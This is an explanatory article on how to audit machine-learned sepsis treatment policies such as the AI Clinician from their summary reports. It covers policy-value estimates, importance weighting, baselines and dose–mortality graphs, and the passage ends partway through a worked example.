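# Auditing Automated Treatment Policies from Summary Outcome Reports

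## What a treatment policy is and what its developers publish

An automated treatment policy is a computer-learned rule that recommends a drug, dose or other intervention for a patient's current condition. Developers derive these rules from the records of past patients, usually by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions and their long-term results. Research groups have built them for problems such as sepsis, HIV, epilepsy and mechanical ventilation. These groups mostly publish aggregate reports, which give averages, counts and graphs over many patients. Clinicians, regulators and reviewers often have to judge a policy without patient-level detail, meaning the course of each patient and the policy's recommendation at every step.

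The AI Clinician is the best-known example. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described it in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting the blood vessels) for adults in intensive care with sepsis, a disordered response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. Doctors vary widely in how they use both treatments. Decades of research have not settled how much fluid a given patient needs or when to start a vasopressor, so the developers thought it worthwhile to analyze records of past decisions.

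### How a policy comes out of hospital records

The developers began with MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and summarised the measurements within each step, including heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory results and existing illnesses. A clustering program then sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar measurements. Each group is called a *state*. The policy bases its recommendations only on the state, so two patients in the same state get the same recommendation even if they look different at the bedside.

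An *action* is a treatment choice for one step. The AI Clinician has five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions, including giving neither. A *trajectory* is a patient's sequence of measurements and treatments, together with the final outcome. Trajectories in the AI Clinician's data averaged about 14 steps, or a little under two and a half days.

The *reward* is the score that the learned rule should make as large as possible. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019), an early critique, gives it as +100 for a patient who survives 90 days and −100 for one who dies, with nothing for what happens in between. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to that critique, defends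 this as a deliberate choice, citing trials in which treatment improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but long-term survival got worse. It defends the four-hour step less strongly, as a "quite coarse" first compromise between the data available and the speed at which patients change.

For each state and action, the developers used the records to estimate how likely a patient was to move to each of the other states, to discharge or to death. They then ran policy iteration, which starts from any treatment rule and calculates the expected final reward from every state under that rule. It switches each state to the action with the best expected reward, and repeats both steps until no switch improves the expected reward. The result is a table of 750 rows, each with one recommended dose pair.

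According to Imperial College London's *The AI Clinician*, the page that accompanies the published code, the developers built 500 models on MIMIC-III training data. They chose the policy with the highest estimated value on a separate part of MIMIC-III, then tested that one policy on eRI, a much larger database belonging to the medical-device company Philips.

The same records also show how often doctors chose each of the 25 actions in every state. This pattern is the *clinicians' policy*, or behaviour policy, and developers compare their own policies against it. To check their model of how patients move between states, Komorowski and colleagues generated 2.5 million virtual trajectories under the clinicians' policy. The death rate was 22.47 percent in these trajectories and 22.5 percent in the real data. This is a good match, but it tests the model only on treatment as doctors already gave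 it.

### Policy value

The *policy value* is the average outcome score expected if every patient were treated under a given policy. It is written V(π) = E[R], where π is the policy, R is a patient's outcome score, or total reward, and E is the average over patients treated under π. Most developers also apply a discount factor, a number just below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step before it is received.

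In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) worked through a sepsis example on MIMIC-III with the same rewards of ±100. Their patients had a death rate of 21 percent and an average stay of 13 steps, and the discount factor was 0.95. The value of the doctors' own treatment is then roughly 0.95¹³ × (100 × 0.79 − 100 × 0.21), or about 30. A policy under which nobody died would score about 50.

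The value of the clinicians' policy can be calculated directly from the records, since the patients received that treatment. No patients were treated under the *audited policy*, the one under examination, so its value has to come from *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates one policy's value from records of patients treated under another. The AI Clinician's developers used importance weights. A patient's outcome counts for more in the estimate if the audited policy would probably have chosen the treatments the patient received, and for little or nothing if it would have chosen others. The estimate can therefore rest on a small and unusual part of the cohort. Another method, *fitted Q-evaluation*, instead fits a model of future outcomes under the audited policy.

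### Sicker patients and untried treatments

Hospital records are not experiments, and two features of them matter for everything a developer can publish.

*Confounding by severity* is the distortion that arises because sicker patients receive more treatment and also die more often. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) give the example of septic patients in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*. The sickest may get fluids earlier than healthier patients and still do worse, so a careless analysis would blame the early fluids.

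An *unsupported action* is a treatment that clinicians gave too rarely to patients in a given condition for the records to show its effect. For example, clinicians almost never withhold vasopressors from patients in deep shock, so hardly any records show how these patients fare without them.

Together, the two can produce alarming advice. Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had been treated aggressively, and many had died. The records held almost no cases of minimal treatment, and the algorithm scored it above aggressive treatment because of those deaths.

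The evidence for each action in a given state can be thin. With 750 states and 25 actions, there are 18,750 pairs to learn about. The cohort in that 2018 study had 19,275 patients with about 13 steps each, which gives some 250,000 observed steps. That would be about 13 per pair if doctors spread their choices evenly, but they do not. The AI Clinician's developers knew of the problem and barred actions that doctors had almost never taken. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, the recommended action was one that patients had received more than 5 percent of the time. In the other 237, close to a third, patients had received it 5 percent of the time or less.

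### The standard displays

Five displays carry most of the argument in the AI Clinician's report, and later developers have largely kept them.

The policy-value plot compares the estimated value of the audited policy with that of the clinicians' policy. It usually also includes two deliberately naive policies, one that never gives a drug and one that picks doses at random. The AI Clinician's version shows the spread of all four values over the 500 models. The plot is meant to show whether patients would have done better on average under the audited policy than under their doctors, which is what most readers want to know.

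A *dose–mortality graph*, also called a U-curve, addresses the same question without estimating value. It plots the death rate against the gap between the dose a patient got and the dose the policy recommended, averaged over the stay. If the curve is lowest where the gap is zero, patients whose doctors happened to agree with the policy died least often. Komorowski and colleagues drew separate graphs for fluids and vasopressors, first with 3,417 patients from MIMIC-III and again with 80,257 from eRI.

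The histogram of recommended doses shows how the policy's prescribing differs from ordinary practice. It counts how often the policy picks each of the 25 combinations, next to the same count for doctors. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and vasopressors for more patients, mostly at low doses.

The feature-importance chart ranks measurements by how well they predict what the policy will recommend. To make theirs, the AI Clinician's developers trained one statistical model to predict whether doctors gave a drug and another to predict whether the policy would recommend it, then compared which measurements each model relied on. The chart is meant to show whether the recommendations follow clinically sensible signs. Komorowski and colleagues agree that it does not explain the recommendation for any individual patient.

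The last item is the patient flow diagram, which shows how many patients the developers started with, whom they excluded and why. Readers should be able to see from it which patients the results describe. In eRI, exclusions reduced more than 3.3 million patients to those 80,257. The developers excluded many patients because they had no sign of sepsis, and others because they came from hospitals whose data the developers doubted. Many hospitals had not recorded the running rate of infusion pumps, and the database contained over 10,000 different free-text labels for prescriptions of norepinephrine, the most commonly used vasopressor in sepsis.

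### What the AI Clinician's authors claimed and disclaimed

The 2018 article's two main claims were that the AI Clinician's treatment had a higher estimated value on average than the doctors', and that mortality among the independent eRI patients was lowest where the doses doctors gave matched the recommended doses. The article also called the recommendations clinically interpretable, based on the feature-importance chart.

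Press accounts were simpler. In Imperial's news release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Wighton reported that researchers had found the technology "to predict the best treatment strategy for patients". *AI clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, a trade-press item, went further and reported that the system matched or beat the human doctors in 98 percent of decisions. No doctor had yet treated a patient on the system's advice, so "beat" can only mean a better estimated result.

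In February 2019, Jeter and colleagues criticized the AI Clinician work, partly over the doses that a rebuilt version recommended for one patient. The developers replied that the system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready as a medical device". They had evaluated it only on past records. They wrote that it "could have learnt some incorrect decisions" and needed further development and prospective testing (on patients followed forward in time) before anyone used it in care. They still held that the approach could narrow the wide variation in how doctors treat sepsis. They also declared that one author worked for Philips Healthcare, the source of the test data, and that another received funding from it.

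### The same format in 2025 and 2026

*Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) closely resembles the AI Clinician's report from eight years earlier. The researchers trained a policy for fluids and vasopressors during major surgery to prevent low blood pressure and acute kidney injury (AKI). They used data from 50,021 operations, 15-minute steps and, like the AI Clinician, 25 actions. Their report has a plot comparing the estimated values of the doctors' treatment, the policy, random doses and no drugs; graphs of kidney injury against excess dose; paired dose histograms; a feature-importance chart; and a flow diagram. The main findings are also similar. The policy had a higher estimated value than the physicians' treatment, and kidney injury was least common where the two agreed. The researchers conclude that using the policy "has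 the potential to lower postoperative AKI" and call for prospective validation. The only patient-level detail is four example operations in a supplement, out of 15,835 in the test set.

The most prominent recent case concerns when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor in septic shock. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data on 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. In the external test data, their rule would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of patients, while doctors started it in 31 percent. They report a higher expected reward for the rule and lower odds of death in hospital when care matched it (odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). They describe this as an association and want randomised trials before bedside use. A later guide for clinicians, *ABC’S of AI* (2026), makes a stronger claim,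 describing the same odds ratio as a projected mortality reduction "if the model had guided vasopressin initiation".

Developers still evaluate newer algorithms retrospectively. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) base their claim of better steroid dosing on fitted Q-evaluation, which gave a value of 1.94 for the policy and 1.84 for clinicians. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses a large language model to propose treatments from a set of 25 vasopressor–fluid actions, and its evaluation is also retrospective. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) states that clinical use of such policies "remains far from reality" and identifies evaluation methods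 as the main obstacle.

### Levels of access

How far an auditor can get beyond these displays depends on what the developers, and the owners of the data, will hand over.

| Access | What the auditor can examine | The AI Clinician's case |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | The displays and the description of methods | All that Jeter and colleagues had |
| Code | Each processing step, which the auditor can rerun on suitable data | Public since January 2019 |
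| Full table of recommendations | The recommended dose in every state | 750 rows |
| Patient trajectories | What happened to each patient, beside what the policy would have recommended | MIMIC-III with its owners' permission; only a subset of eRI |
| Live operation | Recommendations for current patients, either in use or in *silent running*, where the treating staff do not see them | None at the time of the authors' 2019 reply |

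Jeter and colleagues asked for the code to Komorowski and colleagues' system in October 2018, did not have it several months later, and rebuilt the system from the published description. Their version used one-hour steps and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model trained on a small fraction of the data, and that its behaviour proved nothing about theirs. They were right on that narrow point, because an audit of a rebuilt policy tests the rebuilt version rather than the original.

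An auditor who has the code may still be unable to reproduce the policy exactly, because clustering programs start from random positions. When Gottesman and colleagues reran a simpler sepsis pipeline, with 100 states, from four other random starts, the new policies agreed with the original on only about 26 percent of treatment choices. Unless the developers have fixed and published the starting point, an auditor needs the table of recommendations as well as the program that produced it.

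Access to the patient records does not provide the policy either. Zhang and colleagues refer readers to two public databases, which contain the patients' measurements and treatments but not the learned steroid rule. Adiyeke and colleagues keep their records private because the dates and times in them could identify patients, but they offer data on reasonable request.

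## How to check a reported policy value

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) reports a median value of 56.9 for the clinicians' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician on the eRI test data, on a scale from −100 to +100. The AI Clinician's figure depends on how the developers reweighted the records of patients whom doctors had treated. A reader can learn a lot about such a figure with a calculator if the report gives a few supporting numbers.

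### Where the weights come from

Take one patient's trajectory. Its probability under any policy is a product: the chance that the patient arrives in the first state, times the chance that the policy picks the first treatment, times the chance that the patient then moves to the second state, and so on to the end. An importance weight is the probability of the trajectory under the audited policy divided by its probability under the clinicians' policy. The arrival term and the terms for how the patient's body responds are the same in both, because the body responds to the dose, whoever chose it. They cancel, and only the treatment choices remain:

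w = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (p_T/q_T)

Here T is the number of steps, p₁ is the probability that the audited policy would choose the treatment the patient received at step 1, and q₁ is the probability that clinicians would choose it for a patient in that state.

Suppose clinicians chose a patient's three treatments with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, and the audited policy recommends all three with certainty. The patient's weight is 1/(0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8) = 10, so this patient counts ten times. If the policy had recommended something else at even one step, the weight would be zero. Some developers have the policy give every other action a small probability, so a mismatch reduces the weight but not to zero.

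The method's main attraction is that it needs no theory of how sepsis develops. It needs a state description that includes everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome, and Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm this. It also needs the q's, which are unknown, so developers estimate them with a model of doctors' behaviour. Small q's matter most because the method divides by them. In *Position*, a critical reassessment of the field, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) found that their model of doctors' behaviour made its larger errors on these small probabilities. Recalibrating the model, a standard remedy for unreliable probabilities, made the largest weights even larger.

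### How fast the patients run out

If clinicians choose the recommended action half the time, about 3 percent (0.5⁵) of five-step trajectories match the policy throughout. For thirteen-step trajectories, the share is about 1 in 8,000 (0.5¹³), so a test set of 4,000 such patients would contain, on average, about 0.5 matching trajectories.

Longer stays are less likely to match the policy, and those that do match get larger weights. A matching five-step patient has a weight of 2⁵ = 32, and a matching thirteen-step patient has a weight of 2¹³ = 8,192. Most matching patients have had short stays, but a single thirteen-step patient counts as much as 256 five-step patients. With unlimited data this would balance out, but in a real hospital database the long stays are either missing from the estimate or dominate it.

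Clinicians and the policy may agree less than half the time. In eRI, Komorowski and colleagues found that patients received close to the suggested vasopressor dose 58 percent of the time and close to the suggested fluid dose about 36 percent of the time. An action covers both drugs, so by this measure clinicians and the policy agreed on at most 36 percent of actions. If agreement were independent across steps, they would agree on five actions in a row at most 0.36⁵, or 0.6 percent, of the time. The policy's five dose levels are wider than the margins used for that count, so actual agreement on actions could be higher.

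There are two ways to average the weighted outcomes. The ordinary estimator divides by the number of patients, N:

V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

The ordinary importance sampling estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the study were repeated many times, but any single estimate can fall far outside the possible range. In a test set of 4,000 patients, one survivor with a weight of 8,192 adds about 205 to the estimate, on a scale with a maximum of 100. Gottesman and colleagues got ordinary importance sampling estimates that were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

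The weighted estimator, which the AI Clinician's developers used, divides by the sum of the weights instead:

V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

The weighted estimate stays within the range of the recorded outcomes, so it looks reasonable even when it isn't. If one survivor holds nearly all the weight, the estimate is nearly that survivor's score. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is biased, though less so with more data, and that its confidence interval may also be biased. Gottesman and colleagues treat extreme results from the ordinary estimator as a warning about the weighted one, which uses the same patients and weights.

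### Effective sample size

The effective sample size shows how much information is left after weighting:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of patients. If thirty patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the weights sum to 80 and their squares to 2,530, so the effective sample size is 80²/2,530, or about 2.5. The estimate uses data from thirty-one patients but is about as reliable as an average over two or three.

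Gottesman and colleagues reported the most useful published figures for sepsis, from a test set of 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 patients had a non-zero weight under the learned policy, and their stays lasted 3.7 steps, compared with 13 in the whole dataset. The researchers then tried the most favourable case they could construct, a policy that always recommends the action doctors most often chose in that state. Under this policy, 167 patients had a non-zero weight, with stays of 6 steps.

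They call these counts of non-zero weights effective sample sizes, but the formula never gives more than the count, and it gives much less when the weights are uneven. The learned policy's effective sample size was therefore at most 25. Even with 25 equally weighted patients and a true death rate of 20 percent, the standard error would be 8 percentage points, which is larger than any benefit one could reasonably expect from better dosing.

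A bigger database provides proportionally more matching patients. If the same fraction matched in eRI, roughly 500 of its 80,000 patients would have nonzero weight. That would be a respectable sample if the weights were fairly even and the patients typical, and a report can easily show whether they were.

### Turning a value into a death rate

When the only reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death at the end of the record, a value converts roughly into a death rate, m:

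V ≈ γᵀ(100 − 200m)

Here γ is the discount factor and T is the average number of steps. Gottesman and colleagues give this approximation in a footnote. It assumes every patient stays for the average number of steps, so it is good for catching implausible values but too rough for small differences.

In their cohort, where the discount factor γ is 0.95 and T = 13, the maximum value is about 51, reached when nobody dies, unless patients also leave sooner. A value of 40 corresponds to a death rate of 11 percent with this discounting and 30 percent without it. Jeter and colleagues used the undiscounted interpretation for their rebuilt policy, which had a value of 40. Readers therefore need the discount factor to convert a reported value into a death rate.

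A reader can sometimes recover the missing factor, γᵀ, by comparing the clinicians' value with the recorded death rate, because both describe the same patients. In Jeter and colleagues' cohort, 40 percent of patients died, which gives an undiscounted value of 20. They put the clinicians' value at 15 to 20, so any discounting was light, with γᵀ between 0.75 and 1. Their reported policy value of 40 therefore corresponds to a death rate between 23 and 30 percent.

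By the same arithmetic, the AI Clinician's reported value implies almost no deaths. The main text of the 2018 article does not state a discount factor, but it gives hospital mortality in eRI as 16.4 percent, which would make the clinicians' undiscounted value 67. Their reported value is 56.9, so γᵀ is about 0.85. A policy under which nobody died would then score about 85, and the AI Clinician's reported median is 84.5. The result is almost the same if we assume a common discount factor of 0.99 and the 14.4 steps that the developers report for MIMIC-III. Mortality is then about 17 percent for the clinicians, close to the recorded figure, and about 1 percent for the AI Clinician.

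Taken literally, the headline estimate implies that better dosing of two drugs would prevent nearly every hospital death in sepsis. Komorowski and colleagues did not claim this. They wrote that even a small reduction in mortality would save lives, and noted that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that lower sepsis mortality had failed. They made a claim only about the direction of the difference, but if the size of an estimate is not credible, its direction needs separate support.

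The conversion works only for this kind of reward. Some developers reward improvements in organ function or blood chemistry during treatment, and policy values based on those rewards have no fixed relation to deaths. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) calls direct comparisons between policies with different rewards "ill-posed". A gain of 0.1 on one reward scale may be worth more or less than a gain of 10 on another.

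### Estimates that rely on a model

Other methods use the whole cohort by filling the gaps with a model. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that these methods give steadier results than importance weighting but are biased wherever the audited policy leads to patient conditions that are uncommon in the records.

A model-based estimate comes from simulating patients with the table of movements between states, with the audited policy choosing each treatment. The estimate tends to be too high because the learning algorithm chose the actions that did best in that same table, including some that did well only by chance. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, model-based values ranged from about 50 to about 70. A value of 50 already means almost no deaths, and 70 would also require the average stay to fall from 13 steps to about seven.

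The AI Clinician's simulation check used a model of this type and reproduced the recorded death rate almost exactly. Komorowski and colleagues also matched the length of stay, with an average of 14.51 steps in the simulation and 14.42 in the data. The check shows that they built and ran the table correctly. But if the starting states, the doctors' choices and the movements between states are all counted from one set of records, the simulation must return the average death rate and length of stay of those records, apart from random variation and any rare actions left out. This holds even if the 750 states describe patients poorly. The check also doesn't test the importance-weighted estimate, which doesn't use simulated patients. A careful reader would also ask why the recorded death rate in the check is 22.5 percent when the 2018 article gives 90-day mortality in MIMIC-III as 18.9 percent.

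Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the policy value without a simulator. The developers fit a function Q(s, a) that predicts the final score of a patient in state s who receives action a. On the first pass, it predicts only the reward at the current step. On each later pass, it predicts that reward plus the discounted Q of the patient's next state, using the action the audited policy would choose there instead of the doctors' choice. After enough passes, Q covers the whole stay, and the estimate is its average over the patients' first states. The method is again weakest for unsupported actions, where Q has to extrapolate, and each pass carries the resulting error back to earlier steps. The usual confidence interval reflects variation between patients but not this error, so it can be narrow even when the estimate is wrong.

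The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. It starts from a model's prediction and corrects it at each step with the weighted difference between what the model predicted and what happened:

V_DR(sₜ) = V̂(sₜ) + (pₜ/qₜ) × [rₜ + γV_DR(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions, and rₜ is the reward at step t. The bracketed correction averages zero if the model is right, and it offsets the model's error if only the probabilities are right. The estimator is called doubly robust because it needs only the model or the probabilities to be right. In sepsis records both are usually doubtful, and Luo and colleagues concluded that the estimator tended to be doubly "unrobust". Gottesman and colleagues found that it carried over its model's overestimate. A weighted doubly robust estimate suggested that their learned policy did better than the doctors, but the advantage vanished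 when they used weights alone.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, from November 2026, gives doubly robust and fitted Q estimates side by side. The reward is +1 if a patient lives and −1 if the patient dies, so a policy's true value must lie between −1 and +1. The doubly robust estimates fell outside that range for random dosing (−1.498) and for one version of the study's own policy (+1.022). Fitted Q-evaluation gave +0.395 for random dosing.

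The final version scored +0.881 on the doubly robust method and +0.685 on the fitted Q method, above the clinicians on both. Its developers treat such agreement as more informative than either estimate alone, but the two estimates agree much less when converted to death rates. The discount factor was 0.99 and the test patients averaged 9.6 steps, so a policy without deaths would score about 0.92. The doubly robust value therefore implies that 2 percent of patients would die and the fitted Q value implies 13 percent, compared with 15.2 percent who died in the records.

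The value reported for the clinicians' own policy can be checked against the recorded death rate, which was 15.2 percent. Fitted Q-evaluation gave +0.567 for a fitted copy of that policy, which converts to a death rate of about 19 percent. The error of four percentage points is larger than the gap between the recorded rate and the new policy's 13 percent. Some of the error may cancel when one fitted value is subtracted from another, but nobody can tell how much from the values alone. The study also reports that the effective sample size was low for every policy that departed from the clinicians', and that the developers limited each step's probability ratio to between 1/20 and 20. This limit altered nearly half the ratios for the final policy, and an altered ratio no longer reflects how likely the policy was to choose the treatment.

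### Why giving no drugs scored above the clinicians

In most of the 500 models behind the AI Clinician's policy-value plot, the policy of never giving a drug scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues thought this "does not pass the smell test" and asked how not treating septic patients could be better on average.

The policy of giving neither drug scores higher because of how patients are weighted, not because it is better. Every patient who received either drug at any step has a weight of zero or close to it. The estimate then rests on patients whose doctors saw no need for either drug at any point, and most of those patients survive. Gottesman and colleagues also found in their own data that never treating outscored every other policy on one weighted estimator.

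What the two sides disputed was whether the AI Clinician's own score has the same flaw. Jeter and colleagues inferred that it does. Some patients die despite good care, and their deaths count in full against the clinicians. If the audited policy would have treated those patients differently, their weights fall to almost nothing, and so do their deaths. A policy could therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors over the hardest cases, on which it "does not get graded". (Jeter and colleagues also describe the weights as part of the AI Clinician's training. In fact its developers used them only afterwards, to choose among the 500 candidates and to estimate the value of the winner.)

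Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the estimate for the zero-drug policy uses only the healthiest patients and cannot be compared with the estimates for other policies. They denied that the AI Clinician's estimate has the same problem. They argued that a bias towards untreated, healthy patients would make the policy mostly recommend no treatment, whereas the AI Clinician prescribes more vasopressor than doctors do. They added that where the policy and the doctor differ, the data provide little evidence about which of them was right.

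The reply rules out the crudest version of the problem but doesn't answer the inference. Average doses don't show which patients carry the weight, and a policy can recommend plenty of vasopressor overall and still differ from doctors mainly in the patients who die. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of a policy that withholds treatment only from critical patients. Doctors almost never do this, so the weights of those patients tend towards zero, most of the deaths drop out, and an obviously bad policy gets a very high value. The study deliberately avoided off-policy evaluation.

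Comparing the severity and length of stay of the weighted patients with those of the whole cohort would settle the question. Severity on admission is the more decisive measure because no policy can change how sick patients are when they arrive, so correct weights must leave its average unchanged. In the AI Clinician's data, the average initial SOFA score, a 0-to-24 scale of organ failure, was 7.2 in MIMIC-III and 6.4 in eRI. If the weighted average in eRI were also close to 6.4, Jeter and colleagues' objection would be much weaker. If it were 3, the value of 84.5 would describe mildly ill patients. Length of stay is less clear-cut, since a good policy might shorten it, but a fall from 13 steps to 3.7 needs explaining. Neither side offered these figures in the dispute, though anyone with the weights could calculate them in minutes.

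### Comparison with simple baselines

The zero-drug result also suggests an easy test. Readers can check how an estimator scores policies that nobody would defend. If it scores one of them above the doctors, its estimate for the learned policy deserves little trust, even though that policy may be good.

Luo and colleagues applied this test widely in 2024. On the AI Clinician's sepsis task, with in-hospital death as the outcome, they compared ten policies: four learned by reinforcement learning, one trained to imitate doctors, and five simple ones that ignore the patient's condition. They ran 17,550 evaluations across nine measures, three reward designs, 13 patient groups and five repetitions. The simple policies sometimes came out ahead, which should never have happened. Under a reward based on an early-warning score for deterioration, the doctors' recorded average was −4.39, while the weighted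 estimator gave −3.84 for random dosing and −3.78 for drawing doses at doctors' overall rates, regardless of the patient. The policy that used doctors' overall rates also scored higher than every learned policy.

Luo's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (2025), added results for the ±100 reward with a recalibrated model of the doctors' behaviour. The doctors' recorded average was 61.54.

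| Simple policy | Weighted estimate | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Doses drawn at doctors' overall rates | 86.87 | −0.50 |
| Random doses | 86.00 | −0.58 |
| No drugs | 84.29 | −0.91 |
| No drugs or maximum doses, at random | 84.29 | −0.68 |
| Maximum doses | −90.47 | −0.38 |

Four of the five policies scored higher than the doctors under the weighted estimator. Under the doubly robust estimator, all five scored near zero, and the policy of giving everyone maximum doses ranked first, although it had ranked last under the weighted estimator.

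Two quite different policies got exactly the same value, 84.29. Luo used a discount factor of 0.99, and 100 × 0.99¹⁷ is 84.29. This is the score of a patient who survives after 18 four-hour steps, the longest record that a 72-hour window allows. The two values most likely match because survivors with full-length records held nearly all the weight in both estimates. The AI Clinician's estimate in eRI had a lower quartile of 84.3, and its data also covered up to 72 hours. That may be a coincidence, but it is still a good reason to ask for the weights.

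Later work has found the problem in other settings. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, examined ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from MIMIC-III that researchers use to compare algorithms. On a scale where 1 means that everyone survives, random treatment has a value of 0.780 there and the clinicians' policy 0.782. The values are close because the simulator assumes that each unsupported action works about as well as the average of the supported ones. Under the alternative assumption that unsupported actions always lead to death, random treatment falls to 0.008 and the clinicians' policy to 0.416. Alif and colleagues use the two assumptions to bound a policy's value. In the November 2026 language-model study, the developers tested their policy at a second hospital, in Beijing, where random vasopressor dosing and the clinicians both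 scored +0.330 on the doubly robust estimator. They had first restricted every policy except the clinicians' so that it overlapped more with the treatments doctors gave, which probably explains part of the tie.

In a study of insulin dosing, Luo's thesis then uses simple policies to choose between estimators before judging any learned policy. This order is sensible, but some other work still treats a policy's rank on the usual estimators as a main result. For example, *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) presents a language-model system for sepsis as the best of its group on two of three such estimators, over 725 test episodes.

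### Figures to look for beside a value estimate

- The reward for each outcome, the discount factor, the average number of steps and the cohort's death rate. With these a reader can convert the value and see whether the implied death rate is believable.
- The clinicians' value from the same estimator, next to the plain average of their patients' recorded scores. Any gap is an error in a case where the answer is known.
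- The effective sample size by the formula, for each policy separately, and the share of the total weight held by the single heaviest patient.
- Admission severity, length of stay and death rate among the weighted patients, beside the same figures for everyone.
- The cap on the probability ratios, if there is one, and the percentage of ratios it changed.
- Values for giving nothing, for random doses and for doses drawn at doctors' overall rates, from the same estimator and the same patients.
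- A second estimate from a method that fails differently, with both converted to death rates where the reward allows it.
- The number of candidate policies that the developers scored on the data behind the estimate. The best of 500 noisy scores is usually too high, so the value that counts is the one from patients who played no part in the choice, as eRI's did not for the AI Clinician.

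## How to read dose–mortality graphs and comparisons of patients treated as recommended

A dose–mortality graph plots recorded deaths, can use every patient in the cohort, and needs no importance weights or model of future outcomes. It therefore seems to avoid the problems of estimating a policy's value.

To draw a dose–mortality graph, developers subtract the recommended dose from the dose given at each step, average these gaps over each patient's stay, and sort patients into bands by average gap. The AI Clinician's fluid graph runs from 1,200 mL below the recommended dose per four-hour step to 1,200 mL above it.

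The AI Clinician's developers reported that mortality was lowest when the gap between the doctor's dose and the recommended dose was zero. This would be good evidence for the policy if it came from an experiment that assigned the gaps at random, because every band would then contain similar patients and only the doses could explain a difference in deaths. In hospital records, both doses depend on the patient's condition, so the patients in different bands differ from the start. Wighton left this out of Imperial's news release, which told the public that when the doctor's decision differed from the system's, "a patient had a reduced chance of survival".

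The AI Clinician's published percentages give some idea of which patients are near zero on the graph. In eRI, patients received a vasopressor only 17 percent of the time, but their dose matched the recommended one 58 percent of the time. So at least 41 of those 58 percentage points, or about seven matches in ten, must come from steps at which the policy recommended no vasopressor and doctors gave none. Patients who need no vasopressor tend to survive regardless of who advises on the dose.

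### Two bad policies with the same curve

In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, drew the graph for a learned policy on MIMIC-III and got the usual U shape for both fluids and vasopressors. To test the graph, they added curves for two policies that nobody would want, one that picks doses at random and one that never treats anyone. These curves had the same shape, and for vasopressors all three were indistinguishable.

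The no-treatment curve is the easiest to explain. The recommended dose is always zero, so the gap is simply the dose the patient received. The death rate rises with the gap because sicker patients get larger doses. (Strictly, this curve is only the right half of a U, since nobody can receive less than nothing.)

The other two curves resemble it because of how developers divide doses into levels, usually one for no drug and four for the quartiles of the doses that doctors gave. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the lower quartiles lie close to zero. In the AI Clinician, the fluid levels are none, 1–50 mL, 50–180 mL, 180–530 mL and more than 530 mL per step, so three of the five are at or below 180 mL on an axis 2,400 mL wide. Subtracting such a small recommendation hardly moves a patient along the axis, so the gap is nearly the same as the dose given, whatever the policy. Only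 the larger recommendations can move a patient far to the left. If a learned policy recommends them only in severe states, the left side also fills with very sick patients.

Gottesman and colleagues considered using levels of equal width over a narrower range of doses, but nearly all the records would then fall into the first few levels, leaving very few for the sickest patients. They advised researchers to avoid these graphs and ask expert clinicians whether the recommendations make sense.

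### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them mildly ill and half severely ill. Doctors treat all the severely ill patients and none of the mildly ill ones. The treatment works well, but the severely ill patients still die more often.

| | Mild | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| What doctors did | No treatment | Treatment | |
| Deaths in the records | 50 (10%) | 200 (40%) | 250 (25%) |
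| Deaths if nobody were treated | 50 (10%) | 350 (70%) | 400 (40%) |

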